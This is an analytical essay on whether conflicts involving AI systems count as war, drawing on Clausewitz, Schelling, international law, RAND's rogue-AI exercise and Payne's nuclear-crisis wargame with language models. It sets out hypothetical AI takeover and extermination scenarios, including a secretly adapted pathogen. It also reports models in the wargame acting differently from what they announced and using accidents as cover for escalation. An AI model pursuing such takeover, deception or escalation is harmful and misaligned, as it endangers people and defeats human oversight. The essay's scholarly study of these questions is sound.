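An AI system might study its human opponents closely and still aim only to get rid of them. Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes or removes things, from coercion, which gets someone to comply. Brute force needs no cooperation, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. His main example is the American treatment of the Comanches. Raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, but killing them because they were in the way, or because somebody wanted their land, was "pure unilateral force".

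Extermination seems to fail Clausewitz's definition of war, because the dead can't do anyone's will. Attackers who kill a people for its valley take the land against its will, but they don't make it do anything. Yet in Book 1 Clausewitz describes wars as ranging from "a War of extermination" down to an army merely keeping watch. He may have meant destroying an enemy's army and state, which would leave people alive to obey.

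Brute force can also be a means of compulsion. If the Germans at Verdun in 1916 simply wanted to eliminate French infantry as a military obstacle, Schelling says, their offensive was a unilateral exercise of force. But they were also trying to compel France by destroying its army, so the battle easily fits Clausewitz's definition. An AI system that meant to kill everyone would have no demands to make afterwards.

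Scholars of genocide disagree about how close it is to war. Shaw's *What is genocide?* distinguishes it from more legitimate warfare because it targets civilians. His earlier *War and genocide* treats it as a form of war against civilian populations. The Correlates of War project does not count one-sided killing as war, but mass killing often leads to fighting that the project would count. In the University of Sussex's *Understanding genocide*, Shaw says that genocide is usually connected with conventional war and creates new conflicts because the victims resist and other states intervene.

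Victims of an AI system's campaign of extermination would have good reason to resist. Schelling recounts that Genghis Khan at first followed a Mongol creed that the vanquished could never be friends and had to die for the victor's safety. An enemy who knew this had nothing to gain by surrendering. The Khan later gave his enemies a reason to yield by driving captives ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill the captives first. People who learned that an AI system intended to kill them all would, like the Khan's early enemies, have nothing to gain by surrendering. If they fought back and the system had to take their resistance into account, the result would be a war in Clausewitz's sense, even if the system had no demands.

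Humans would need time to organise resistance, but an AI system might release a pathogen everywhere at once and kill everyone within a day. Clausewitz considered something like this in the abstract. He thought both sides would go to the utmost extreme only if a war broke out suddenly, with no connection to earlier politics, consisted of a single decisive act or several simultaneous ones, and settled matters completely. He denied that real wars are like this, partly because no state can use its whole territory, population and alliances in a single moment. The pathogen attack might meet all of these conditions, but Clausewitz was imagining two sides that both strained to the utmost. Here one side would die before it knew it had an enemy, so the attack would be slaughter rather than war.

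### A takeover that nobody resists

An AI system could also gain control of governments and economies without killing anyone. Whether this was war would depend on why nobody resisted. Denmark was almost unharmed in the Second World War by European standards, but as Schelling says, "it was violence that made the Danes submit". If governments gave in because an AI system had proved it could cut off every city's water, it would have compelled them. Clausewitz says that a belligerent can make its enemy submit either by disarming him or by putting him in danger of being disarmed, so a takeover without bloodshed could still be war.

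Governments might instead hand tasks to an AI system one after another, because it did each one better, until no official could overrule it. Clausewitz describes a similar loss of independence in Book 6, in his discussion of the partition of Poland by Russia, Prussia and Austria. He argues that Poland had stopped being independent in practice long before it vanished from the map. Foreign armies had jostled one another there for a century as if it were a public road, and the Russians already felt at home. He exaggerates how quietly Poland fell, since Poles fought Russia in 1792 and 1794, but a country can lose its independence so gradually that there is no obvious moment to start defending it.

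A gradual takeover with no force behind it would not be a war. Wadiwel might disagree, since he draws on Michel Foucault's idea that sovereignty is a continuing victory in a war. That idea would fit if the AI system was ready to use force against anyone who tried to take back control. People might then be obeying only because they expected to lose, and the peace would depend on a threat. If the AI system would give up control when asked, it would have used no force of any kind, though asking might be the only reliable way to find out whether it would.

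### Telling war from disaster, slaughter and policing

A practical test has to rely on what an AI system does, because people under attack can't find out whether it is conscious or what it thinks of them.

Violence that serves no purpose is not war. If a faulty AI system in a chemical plant releases a cloud of gas, thousands of people may die although nothing was trying to harm them or to gain anything by it. That is a disaster, and Compagnoni's phrase "an unnatural disaster" suits it better than it suits a deliberate attack. An AI system that changes its methods when they stop serving its end is acting for a purpose, so its violence is not a disaster of this kind.

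An AI system that kills people is slaughtering them rather than waging war if they neither organise to resist by force nor give up, under threat, something they would otherwise have defended.

Where people do resist, whether the fight is a war depends on whether the AI system adjusts to their decisions. It might guard the places it expects them to attack, make threats or offers, or withdraw from areas where it would lose too much by staying. If it does such things, the fight is a war, leaving aside the doubt about whether a lone AI system can be a belligerent. If it only repairs the damage and carries on, the violence is not war, because people are defending themselves but the system isn't fighting them.

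Policing could pass the test as it stands, because police also anticipate resistance and make threats. Schelling notes that societies deal with criminals mostly by punishing them afterwards or threatening to, rather than by walling everyone else off from them. But police act against people who break rules that most others obey. An AI system that ruled a city and shot looters would be policing it, however brutally. If the residents formed an armed movement and fought back, the system would be at war with them. This would be true even if they were not trying to overthrow the system, since Sarkees counts some colonial uprisings over a single policy as wars, such as the Hut Tax War.

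Some cases would be hard to classify. A slaughter can become a war when the survivors organise and the AI system starts to adjust to them, but nobody may be able to say exactly when that happened. Automated defences that respond to every attack by fixed rules also adjust to what people do, but only in ways someone planned beforehand.

A secret attack would be even harder to classify. Suppose an AI system releases a disease, watches how health officials respond, and alters the pathogen to defeat each new measure. The officials believe they are fighting a natural epidemic. Each side's actions affect the other's, and the AI system treats the officials as opponents, but the officials don't know they have an opponent. Clausewitz's defender knows that someone is trying to take something from him. The officials might have almost lost by the time they discovered the attack, but the struggle would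 probably become a war at that point.

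## Would a fight between AI systems with no human side be war?

People under attack by an AI system bring their own fears and politics to the fight. Two AI systems in a dispute with each other might have neither, and they might not need to fight. If both could work out who would win, they could settle the dispute on that basis without a war.

### War by algebra

Clausewitz considered and dismissed this possibility near the start of *On War*. If war were only calculation between governments, he reasoned, they would eventually not need armies, because comparing each side's strength would decide the outcome. He called this a kind of war by algebra and thought the wars against Napoleon had shown how wrong the idea was. Compagnoni reads Clausewitz as holding that passion makes such a war impossible.

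In Book 1, chapter 2, Clausewitz says that when the sides in a combat are very unequal, they can measure their strength by a mere estimate, and the weaker side gives way at once. But he ruled out settling an entire war by such calculation.

Compagnoni asks what would happen if AGIs commanded both sides. With a human on either side, the algebra could still fail, because a passionate superior might overrule the AGI's calculation, or a human enemy might fight on irrationally and force the AGI to use violence. Two AGI commanders might agree that a battle should not take place. They might also calculate its likely result and then each destroy its own resources to match, which Compagnoni calls "self-violence". He compares this to a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, "A Taste of Armageddon", in which two planets let computers fight their war and then execute the citizens the computers list as casualties.

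It may seem odd to destroy anything once both sides know how a war would end. Suppose that one AI system has 100 armed drones and another has 60, and both calculate that in a war over some data centres the stronger side would lose 20 drones and the weaker side all 60. Under Compagnoni's arrangement, each side would scrap the drones it would have lost, 80 in total, and the stronger side would take the data centres. Both sides could keep their drones if the weaker side simply handed over the data centres.

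But the weaker side would then still have 60 drones and could try to take the data centres back. Scrapping those drones would disarm it, as a real war would have. With no drones left, though, it couldn't stop the other side from taking everything else it has. It would therefore have good reason to refuse to scrap them, unless both sides scrapped their weapons in small steps and could watch each other do it.

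### A war, a treaty or something else?

People discussing AI online have proposed a less wasteful way to settle such a conflict. Two AI systems on the brink of war would choose a way to predict the war's outcome and commit in advance to accept the result. They might simulate the war, or fight a real one over 1% of what is in dispute.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) formally studies a related idea, using games in which each player hands its decisions to a computer program. Each program has a default policy, such as fighting for a territory, and checks what would happen if both programs followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful, they renegotiate, looking for an outcome that is better for both. For instance, they could accept a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that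 it would have won the war.

It is hard to call any of this war if fighting defines war. Clausewitz says that war has only one means, the fight, and that destroying the enemy's forces and preserving one's own always go together. Compagnoni thinks self-violence would respect what Clausewitz called the "dominance of the destructive principle", but that principle is about destroying the enemy's forces. A belligerent that wrecks its own army helps the enemy. Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped dozens of their own battleships, finished and unfinished, under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and nobody thinks they were at war with each other.

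There is still a case for calling it war. Clausewitz says that combat decides matters even when it does not take place, because everyone acts on an assumption about how it would end. He compares the decision by arms to a "supreme court" to which either side can appeal, so a belligerent that relies on gentler methods must make sure that its opponent won't resort to force. A settlement based on predicting who would win still depends on combat in this sense, because it ignores who has the better claim.

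However, this argument is too broad, because it implies that a great many ordinary treaties are also wars. In any dispute between armed states, the range of deals both sides would accept depends on what each could get by fighting.

Whether the settlement counts as war seems to depend on how the two systems reached it. If one has massed its forces and made a demand, and the other calculates the likely outcome and yields, the first has compelled the second by threatening it. That is a bloodless war, like those Clausewitz describes in which armies won by manoeuvre. If the two agreed on the procedure beforehand and follow it without threats, they have a treaty, which is unusual only because a forecast determines its terms.

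The war over 1% is different again because it involves real combat. It would be a small war whose result both sides had promised to extend to everything else. The loser would still have most of its forces and might decide to use them. Clausewitz warns a general who prefers bloodless methods to keep his eye on the enemy, or he may have to defend himself with a dress rapier against a sharp sword.

### Why they might fight anyway

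Clausewitz argued that passion keeps wars from being settled by calculation, which he called "war by algebra", but other obstacles would remain without it. Forecasting the outcome requires accurate information about both sides, including their secret weapons. These would be hard to disclose because, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains, parties cannot credibly commit not to exploit information once they have seen it. Companies use non-disclosure agreements, which need costly monitoring and lawsuits afterwards, but two AI systems preparing for war would have no court to enforce such an agreement.

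States have the same difficulty with arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that treaties often fail because the inspections that would prove compliance also expose military secrets. The risk of exposure is greater when a technology is closely integrated with everything else a state does. An AI system may be an extreme case, since the same software could plan its attacks and do all its other work.

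The two systems could instead give their secrets to a neutral calculator. Each would have to trust whoever built it, and the calculator would need enough power to enforce its answer, since otherwise the loser could ignore the answer. That much power would make it something like a government over both systems.

More intelligent AI systems might not be more candid. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as AI systems become more capable, their incentives to keep secrets will limit what they share more than technical constraints do. An agent unsure about its opponent has to choose between demanding more and lowering the risk of refusal. Two agents can both take this gamble and end up with incompatible demands, without passion or any mistake in their reasoning.

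The part of the proposal most likely to work is its use of promises, because AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that governments can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests that an AI system could deploy subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. It could then promise to cooperate if its opponent had made the same promise. But the Center also warns that several parties could bind themselves to incompatible demands. AI systems that had truly done so could not back down, as human governments still might. An audit also proves little unless the auditor knows that the inspected code is the code being run.

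*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines a way to make failed bargaining less destructive. Developers give an agent a substitute goal, so that it cares as much about preventing some harmless event as about preventing a real loss. An enemy that would have threatened to burn down a data centre could then threaten to delete a worthless file and get the same response. If the agent refused and the enemy carried out its threat, nothing of value would be lost. The enemy has to believe that the agent cares about the file, so this scheme too depends on a credible commitment. If it worked, one AI system could compel another without violence, and Clausewitz's definition of war would not cover that.

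All these schemes assume that the AI systems want to avoid a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) points out that a conflict people would consider very harmful might not be harmful by the AI systems' own standards. A system with backups of itself might not mind losing thousands of running copies, and it might care even less about the destruction of cities around its enemy's data centres.

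Calculation also threatens chance, another part of the trinity. Compagnoni says that an intelligence that kept growing would in theory approach perfect knowledge and meet almost none of what Clausewitz called friction, the accidents and uncertainties that spoil plans in war. In practice it would never reach perfect knowledge, because nobody can remove every mismatch between a model and the events it describes. He still expects an AGI to suffer negligible friction compared with human commanders.

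Two AI systems could settle without perfect knowledge if they agreed on the odds, but agreeing would be hard. Each would have to predict the other's plans, and each gains by being hard to predict. A system that learns it is likely to lose can also change its plan, which makes the forecast out of date. Clausewitz observed that war changes what the belligerents want, so a full forecast would have to predict those changes too.

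### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on how well AI systems predict each other in a crisis. Payne, a professor at King's College London who writes on strategy and AI, had three language models lead two invented nuclear powers against each other. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

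One of the invented states had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose what to do, which could differ from what it had announced. Its options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and it had to choose before seeing its opponent's action.

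The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, which built trust, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70% of its moves. GPT-5.2 was restrained in matches without a deadline and lost all of them, but it won 75% of matches with a deadline. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down, shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

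That reversal counts against war by algebra. Anyone who had calculated GPT-5.2's chances from the matches without a deadline would have put them at zero, although its forces were just as strong in the matches with one. The models also met the condition of reciprocity much better than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they kept track of each other's records, guessed what the opponent believed, and planned around it.

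Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the matches. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of matches, but that figure may overstate how often anyone used a weapon, because he counts every move from that level upwards and two of the higher options are only threats. Full-scale nuclear attacks on cities occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and simulated accidents caused the other two by turning a final warning and a more limited nuclear campaign by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks.

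At least one accident happened in 86% of matches, but this is little evidence about AI systems because Payne built the accidents in, giving every nuclear-level move a 5 to 15% chance of turning into a more drastic one. At 10% a move, twenty such moves would produce at least one accident in about 88% of matches. The models' responses are more informative. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and some models tried to exploit this. Claude reasoned that its opponent might take an accident for part of a calculated strategy, which could provide cover for its next, deliberate escalation. Payne sees support here for Clausewitz's view that friction pervades war. The matches do show that AI systems can't eliminate friction just by calculating when its source is outside their control, though here that source was a random number generator.

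No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for the models to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game may also explain the escalation. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and the briefings described backing down as a disaster. One said that the winner would take everything and that there was "no partial victory". Two AI systems might behave differently if they could divide what they were fighting over. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute. They argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of such escalation is still unknown.

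Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame run with language models should inform military planning or policy without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. One concern is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens next in the simulation. Payne avoided half of this problem by using fixed formulas to decide the results of each move. But he acknowledges that 21 matches are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. He also expected the models he tested to be replaced, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

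These matches are limited evidence on whether AI systems could wage war on each other, mainly because the models were playing people. Each received a biography, a temperament and a set of national interests. When Claude wrote that a defeat would end its "personal legacy", it was speaking as a politician Payne had invented. The models themselves did affect the matches, since they behaved differently with the same briefings. But because people supplied the purposes, the matches are no evidence that AI systems would have their own reasons to fight, though they are good evidence that such systems can fight an opponent who reacts.

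### Wars within AI societies

Compagnoni thinks a fight between AI systems with no human side might be war. He writes that if AGIs formed a society with norms and shared understandings, they could have "AGI social wars" for their own social reasons. He takes the idea from research on artificial life, which suggests that machines could organise themselves into societies with rules for trading and fighting.

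Clausewitz remarked that war belongs to human social life, and this is a better answer to that remark than war by algebra is. AI systems that traded with each other and governed themselves would have a social life that war could be part of, though not a human one. A strict reader could still refuse to call their fighting "war", and Compagnoni himself expects that people will need a new word. But if rival groups of AI systems made demands, attacked and came to terms, the new word would describe much the same activity.

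A fight between two single AI systems would be harder to call war. In Book 1, chapter 2, Clausewitz says that war is not a contest of individual against individual, and describes each side as an organised whole made up of many parts. A system that ran as thousands of coordinated copies might fit this description. But if the copies all had the same goals, there would be no differences among them for politics to reconcile.

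It is also less clear what would count as violence. Deleting a copy that its owner can restore in a minute is not much like killing a soldier. Stone reads Clausewitz as allowing that force can break things as well as kill people. By that standard, AI systems that blew up each other's power stations would be using force, but a system that locked a rival out of an account would not.

Nobody has reported a fight between AI systems acting for themselves. Criminals write malware that removes rival malware from the computers it infects, but they set the goals on both sides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face developed rules for working together, but they formed one group, with no rival group to fight.

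Evidence of a war within an AI society would have to show at least two groups, with one using or threatening force to make the other do something, and the other resisting and adapting. The evidence would be stronger if the attacks stopped when the demand was met, since this would suggest that they served a purpose. A truce that each group enforced against its own members would be especially strong evidence, because a malfunction would not produce one.

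The hardest thing to establish would be that the AI systems were fighting for a purpose of their own. Researchers could investigate this by putting two groups of agents with different tasks in a sealed environment without enough computing power for both. The agents could trade, make agreements and sabotage each other, but would not be told to compete. If they sabotaged each other only until their tasks were done, they would have been fighting for ends that people had set. If they kept fighting afterwards, over territory they no longer needed or a broken agreement, the conflict would be much harder to trace back to anything a human had asked for.

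## How would governments and the law classify an attack that no human ordered?

A government under attack may have to decide how to respond before it knows who or what is responsible. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise on this problem in 2025 in which the attacker turned out to be a rogue AI. The players' response depended heavily on who the attacker was, and they wanted to know its aims. Those aims matter much less under international law's tests for when fighting counts as an armed conflict.

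### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

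In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. In the second turn, set one week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

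In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and said the United States would have to respond assertively to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They recognised that these responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

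The damage was the same in each case, so the players were not judging the attack by its violence. But they could have wanted to cooperate with China and still considered the AI's attack an act of war, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated while both were at war with Hitler. Smith and colleagues do not record whether the players would have called the AI's attack an act of war too.

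In all four runs, the players also wanted to counterattack once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted rules of engagement for such an enemy. They also wanted to understand the AI's motivations and psychology so that they could communicate with it, a goal that would make no sense in a natural disaster. Finally, they wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was intentional or accidental, which is much the same as telling a war from a disaster.

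However, they did not treat the AI as an ordinary enemy. They asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, but the report lists no request for ways to deter the AI. That is understandable, because you can't deter an opponent without knowing something it would hate to lose.

In two runs, the players also discussed whether civilians could help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Some thought they could, but others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed for its recovery, and the players never agreed. A government in this position might have to restrain its own angry citizens, even though the attacker felt no anger.

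The exercise was small. Its four runs had 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of them. In the third run, only one of the 12 players was a current or former official. RAND's staff wrote the scenario, changed it slightly between runs, took the notes and decided which issues mattered most. Smith and colleagues present their findings as an initial view and acknowledge that it is unclear how a loss of control over AI would happen.

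The exercise's most serious limitation for the question of war is that RAND had written both turns in advance, so the AI agents would do the same things in the second turn whatever the players recommended in the first. An opponent that cannot react does not meet the condition of reciprocity. The exercise therefore gives some idea of how American officials might first think about a rogue AI, but not of how they would fight one that responded to their actions.

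The players' worry about attribution seems well founded. They expected the government to need help from AI companies, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Compelling an enemy or disabling a hazard

Some players suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons. A month after RAND published its report, Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's four authors, examined these weapons and other options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). He considers only the most extreme case, in which an AI system has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone.

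One way to fight a rogue AI is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Another is to shut down the internet. A third is to release specialised AI programs. Some of these, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Others would find and delete it.

Vermeer does not think any of these remedies would be reliable. He roughly estimates that it would take 150 nuclear detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely, and a shutdown would at best contain the AI while depriving people of services they depend on. A program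 strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be too independent for people to control. He concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most because the available remedies are so poor.

These measures are all meant to hinder, contain or eradicate the AI. Vermeer deliberately leaves out ways to "deter, coerce, or persuade" it, although he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. The measures he does include look more like pest control than war, since a deleted AI system can't do anyone's will.

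But a campaign of extermination can be a war if the attacker has to adjust to its victims' resistance, and that should be true whether the attackers are people or an AI system.

Vermeer expects the AI to resist at almost every step. It might find new routes through the internet, restore itself from backups, adapt to the vermin or use their off switch against them. He argues that a nuclear pulse would make sense only if it damaged the AI's ability to pursue its objectives more than it damaged people's ability to keep fighting it. Engineers fighting a flood don't have to make this comparison, because a flood has no objectives.

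Governments could also use some of the same tools to compel an AI. They might cut the power to one data centre and offer to spare the rest if the AI withdrew from the factories it had seized. For this to work, the AI would have to understand the offer, value what it stood to lose, and believe that people would keep their word. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse over a whole continent would suit this purpose poorly because it would leave little to spare. Whether a measure compels the AI or only disables it therefore depends less on the technology than on whether the AI can save anything by giving in.

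### The Tadić test

International law has one set of rules on whether a country may use force and another on how both sides must behave during fighting. The second set, called the law of armed conflict, protects civilians and prisoners. It also allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters in circumstances where police would have to try to arrest a criminal. It applies only during an armed conflict, so a government has to know whether it is in one.

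The usual test for an armed conflict comes from *The Prosecutor v. Tadić, Appeals Chamber, Jurisdiction* (1995), a decision of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a defendant, had challenged the tribunal's right to try him. The judges held that any resort to armed force between states is an armed conflict. When a state fights a non-state group, or two such groups fight each other, the violence must be "protracted" and the groups must be organised. Later courts have turned this into two criteria, intensity and organisation. In a judgment reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the judges explain that these criteria separate armed conflict from banditry, short-lived insurrections and terrorism.

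Neither criterion concerns the purpose of the fighting. The ICTY made this explicit in 2005, when it tried Fatmir Limaj and two other members of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) over crimes at a prison camp in 1998. Their lawyers denied that there had been an armed conflict in Kosovo at the time, arguing in part that the Serbian forces had come to drive out a population and not to defeat the KLA. The judges were not convinced, and held that in any case the purpose of the armed forces is "irrelevant" because only intensity and organisation count.

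The judges ruled only that the existence of an armed conflict does not depend on which purpose it has. Their wording would also cover a belligerent with no purpose at all, though they had no reason to consider one, because nobody at the trial had suggested that the Serbian army was fighting for nothing. Clausewitz, by contrast, thought that war without a political purpose would be senseless.

Limaj's lawyers also argued that purely one-sided force cannot be the start of an armed conflict, which is close to Clausewitz's requirement of reciprocity. The judges replied that the fighting in Kosovo had not been one-sided. The KLA was smaller and worse equipped, but it often resisted effectively and tied up Serbian forces with guerrilla tactics. The judges therefore did not decide whether the slaughter of people who could not resist would be an armed conflict.

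The attack in the RAND exercise might not have met the test at first, because twenty-six deaths in a single attack look more like terrorism than protracted violence. The ICTY treated the spread of clashes over territory and time, increases in government forces and the attention of the UN Security Council as signs of intensity. By the second turn, agents were taking over factories around the world, and a government that sent troops against them might well have been able to cite such signs.

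It would have found organisation harder to prove. The KLA was an underground movement whose leaders had no fixed base, met irregularly and relied mainly on telephone and fax. Still, they appointed commanders for seven zones, arranged supplies of weapons, issued dozens of communiqués and gave soldiers written regulations. AI agents could do much of this without offices or uniforms. Those that attacked Hugging Face already had coordinators and rules, though their attack came nowhere near the required intensity. The players in the RAND exercise knew only that there were many agents, not whether any of them took orders from others.

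### Can an armed group have no human members?

The KLA's members were people, and the Tadić judges presumably never imagined a group without any. Radin and Coats (2016) consider a similar case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict*. They ask whether an armed group would still count as organised if it relied heavily on weapons that choose and attack targets without further human help.

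They give three reasons for requiring organisation. The requirement excludes private violence, because the parties to a conflict are supposed to be collectives. Organisation also used to be a practical necessity, since only a coordinated group could do enough damage. Their most important reason is that a group must be able to obey the law of armed conflict, even if it doesn't actually do so, and this takes some kind of command with control over the members.

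Machines don't need food, barracks or pay, and they could replace the men at a roadblock, so a group that used them could manage with a much simpler command. Radin and Coats don't see this as a problem, because a simpler group may find it easier to obey the law. They are less sure about a group that shrank to five people whose machines could do as much damage as an army. Five people can obey the law, and a country they attacked would still need the law of armed conflict. But the drafters of the law probably never thought of five people as a party to a conflict, and counting them as one would leave the requirement of organisation almost meaningless.

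Radin and Coats also consider a group that releases large numbers of machines and cannot correct them when circumstances change. Such a group might lose the ability to obey the law, and therefore its status as an organised armed group.

Suppose the five people then die and their machines keep fighting for their own goals. If the machines themselves are the group, the lack of human control is no longer evidence that the group is disorganised. The machines would need enough control over one another to enforce rules such as sparing civilians and caring for the wounded. AI agents might be better at this than the KLA was, since a coordinator could send the same order to thousands of agents at once. The group would also be large enough if each machine counted as a member rather than a weapon.

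The law seems to apply only to people. The legal scholar Dustin Lewis holds that international law currently essentially presupposes that legal agents are human. If he is right, AI systems have no duties under the law of armed conflict, and it makes little sense to ask whether they can carry them out. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes international law as "technologically neutral", meaning that it applies whatever technology people use. This principle concerns the tools people fight with, and it doesn't follow that a tool can become a party to a conflict. A group with no human members would therefore probably not qualify as a party today, even if it met the criteria of intensity and organisation as worded.

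Calling a rogue AI an armed group would take nothing away from the AI, but it could matter a great deal to people living near the data centre that runs it. In an armed conflict, a government may bomb a data centre even if it expects to kill some civilians, as long as the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Peacetime law is stricter. Radin and Coats observe that some states now see the law of armed conflict as giving them more freedom to act, while human rights law often protects people better. So a government might be eager to use the armed-group label, and nearby residents would have good reason to object.

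Courts have treated both casualties and destroyed property as signs that fighting is intense enough to be an armed conflict, without ranking them. If a wrecked drone counted as much as a dead soldier, a battle fought entirely by cheap drones could start an armed conflict, and each side could then lawfully kill people for belonging to the other group. Radin and Coats note that human life has the highest value under the law. If courts weighed damage that way, a fight between two AI societies might not count as an armed conflict until it began to hurt people.

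### Self-defence against an AI system

A government does not need a right of self-defence under international law to cut the power to a data centre on its own territory. It may need one to act against an AI running in another country, because the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Charter allows self-defence in response to an "armed attack", and lawyers disagree about whether an attack has to be intentional to qualify.

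International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) cites the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The article interprets the judgment to mean that an operation's "scale and effects" determine whether it is an armed attack, regardless of the weapon or the attacker's intent. On that interpretation, an attack that no human ordered could qualify. But the court took some account of aim in its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It noted that a missile that hit an American-flagged tanker could not have been aimed at that ship, and had only been programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters.

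Two articles discuss AI systems that states use. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, discusses AI as an aid to governments deciding how to defend themselves. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks whether a state breaks the ban on force when its AI system attacks something nobody meant it to attack, for example if a drone mistakes a civilian for a terrorist or a cyber operation spreads to a third country's computers.

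According to Buchan, most commentators who discuss intention think a state breaks the ban on force only if it meant to use force against the state it hit. One of them, Olivier Corten, reasons that a state that resorts to force intends to make the other state "do or not do something", which is very nearly Clausewitz's definition of war.

Buchan rejects the intention requirement and would hold states responsible whether or not they were at fault. He argues that the UN Charter bans violence, which usually coerces somebody but need not. Some supporters of the requirement treat the Charter as a continuation of the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, whose signatories renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". Buchan replies that the Charter's word "force" covers more than the pact's word "war". If he is right, governments first outlawed something like war as Clausewitz described it, and later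 adopted a ban that did not depend on that description.

On Buchan's view, a state that released a military hacking agent could be responsible for using force if the agent wrecked a neighbour's power grid, even if nobody ordered the attack. His argument is less useful when an AI escapes from a private company, because the law does not normally treat a company's acts as those of the state. The state might still have failed to take reasonable care to prevent harm to other countries.

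The country under attack might then want to strike data centres in a state that had not attacked it. Several governments have justified attacks on armed groups abroad by saying that the host state was unwilling or unable to deal with them, and a host might well be unable to deal with a rogue AI. But this argument is controversial even when the group is human, and it would be weaker still if an AI system could not, in law, commit an armed attack. The host's consent would avoid the problem, so the players in the RAND exercise also chose the legally safest course when they sought China's cooperation.

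Vermeer's options would be much harder to justify. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a state's autonomous cyber tools can amount to an unlawful use of force if they affect other countries, unless the state is acting in self-defence, though the threshold is uncertain. Digital vermin would have to spread wherever the AI had gone, possibly into other countries. Self-defence is a right to use force against an attacker, but a nuclear pulse could black out countries that had attacked nobody.

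A government might do better to argue that the AI was a hazard. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker aground outside British waters, to burn the oil it was leaking. International lawyers still cite the case as an example of necessity, the plea that a state had no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger. Nobody thinks Britain was at war with the ship or with Liberia. But necessity does not excuse breaches of the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression, and bombing a wreck is minor compared with disabling a continent's electronics.

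### Where the lawyers and Clausewitz disagree

Identical copies of an AI system have no differing interests to reconcile, so they are an odd community in Clausewitz's terms. This would not matter under the Tadić test, which requires control over a group's members but does not require their interests to differ. If the law came to accept AI systems as members of armed groups, the copies' perfect agreement would make their group easier to recognise as organised.

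An AI force that could not tell civilians from soldiers might be unable to obey the law of armed conflict, and Radin and Coats think that an armed group must at least be able to obey it. Clausewitz had no such requirement, and he described the restrictions of international law as "almost imperceptible and hardly worth mentioning".

Governments that gave in to an AI system's threats without a fight might have lost a war in Clausewitz's sense, but under the Tadić test there would be no armed conflict, because there would have been no protracted violence. When the conqueror is a state, however, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to the occupation even if nobody resists it, so they would cover a case like Germany's invasion of Denmark.

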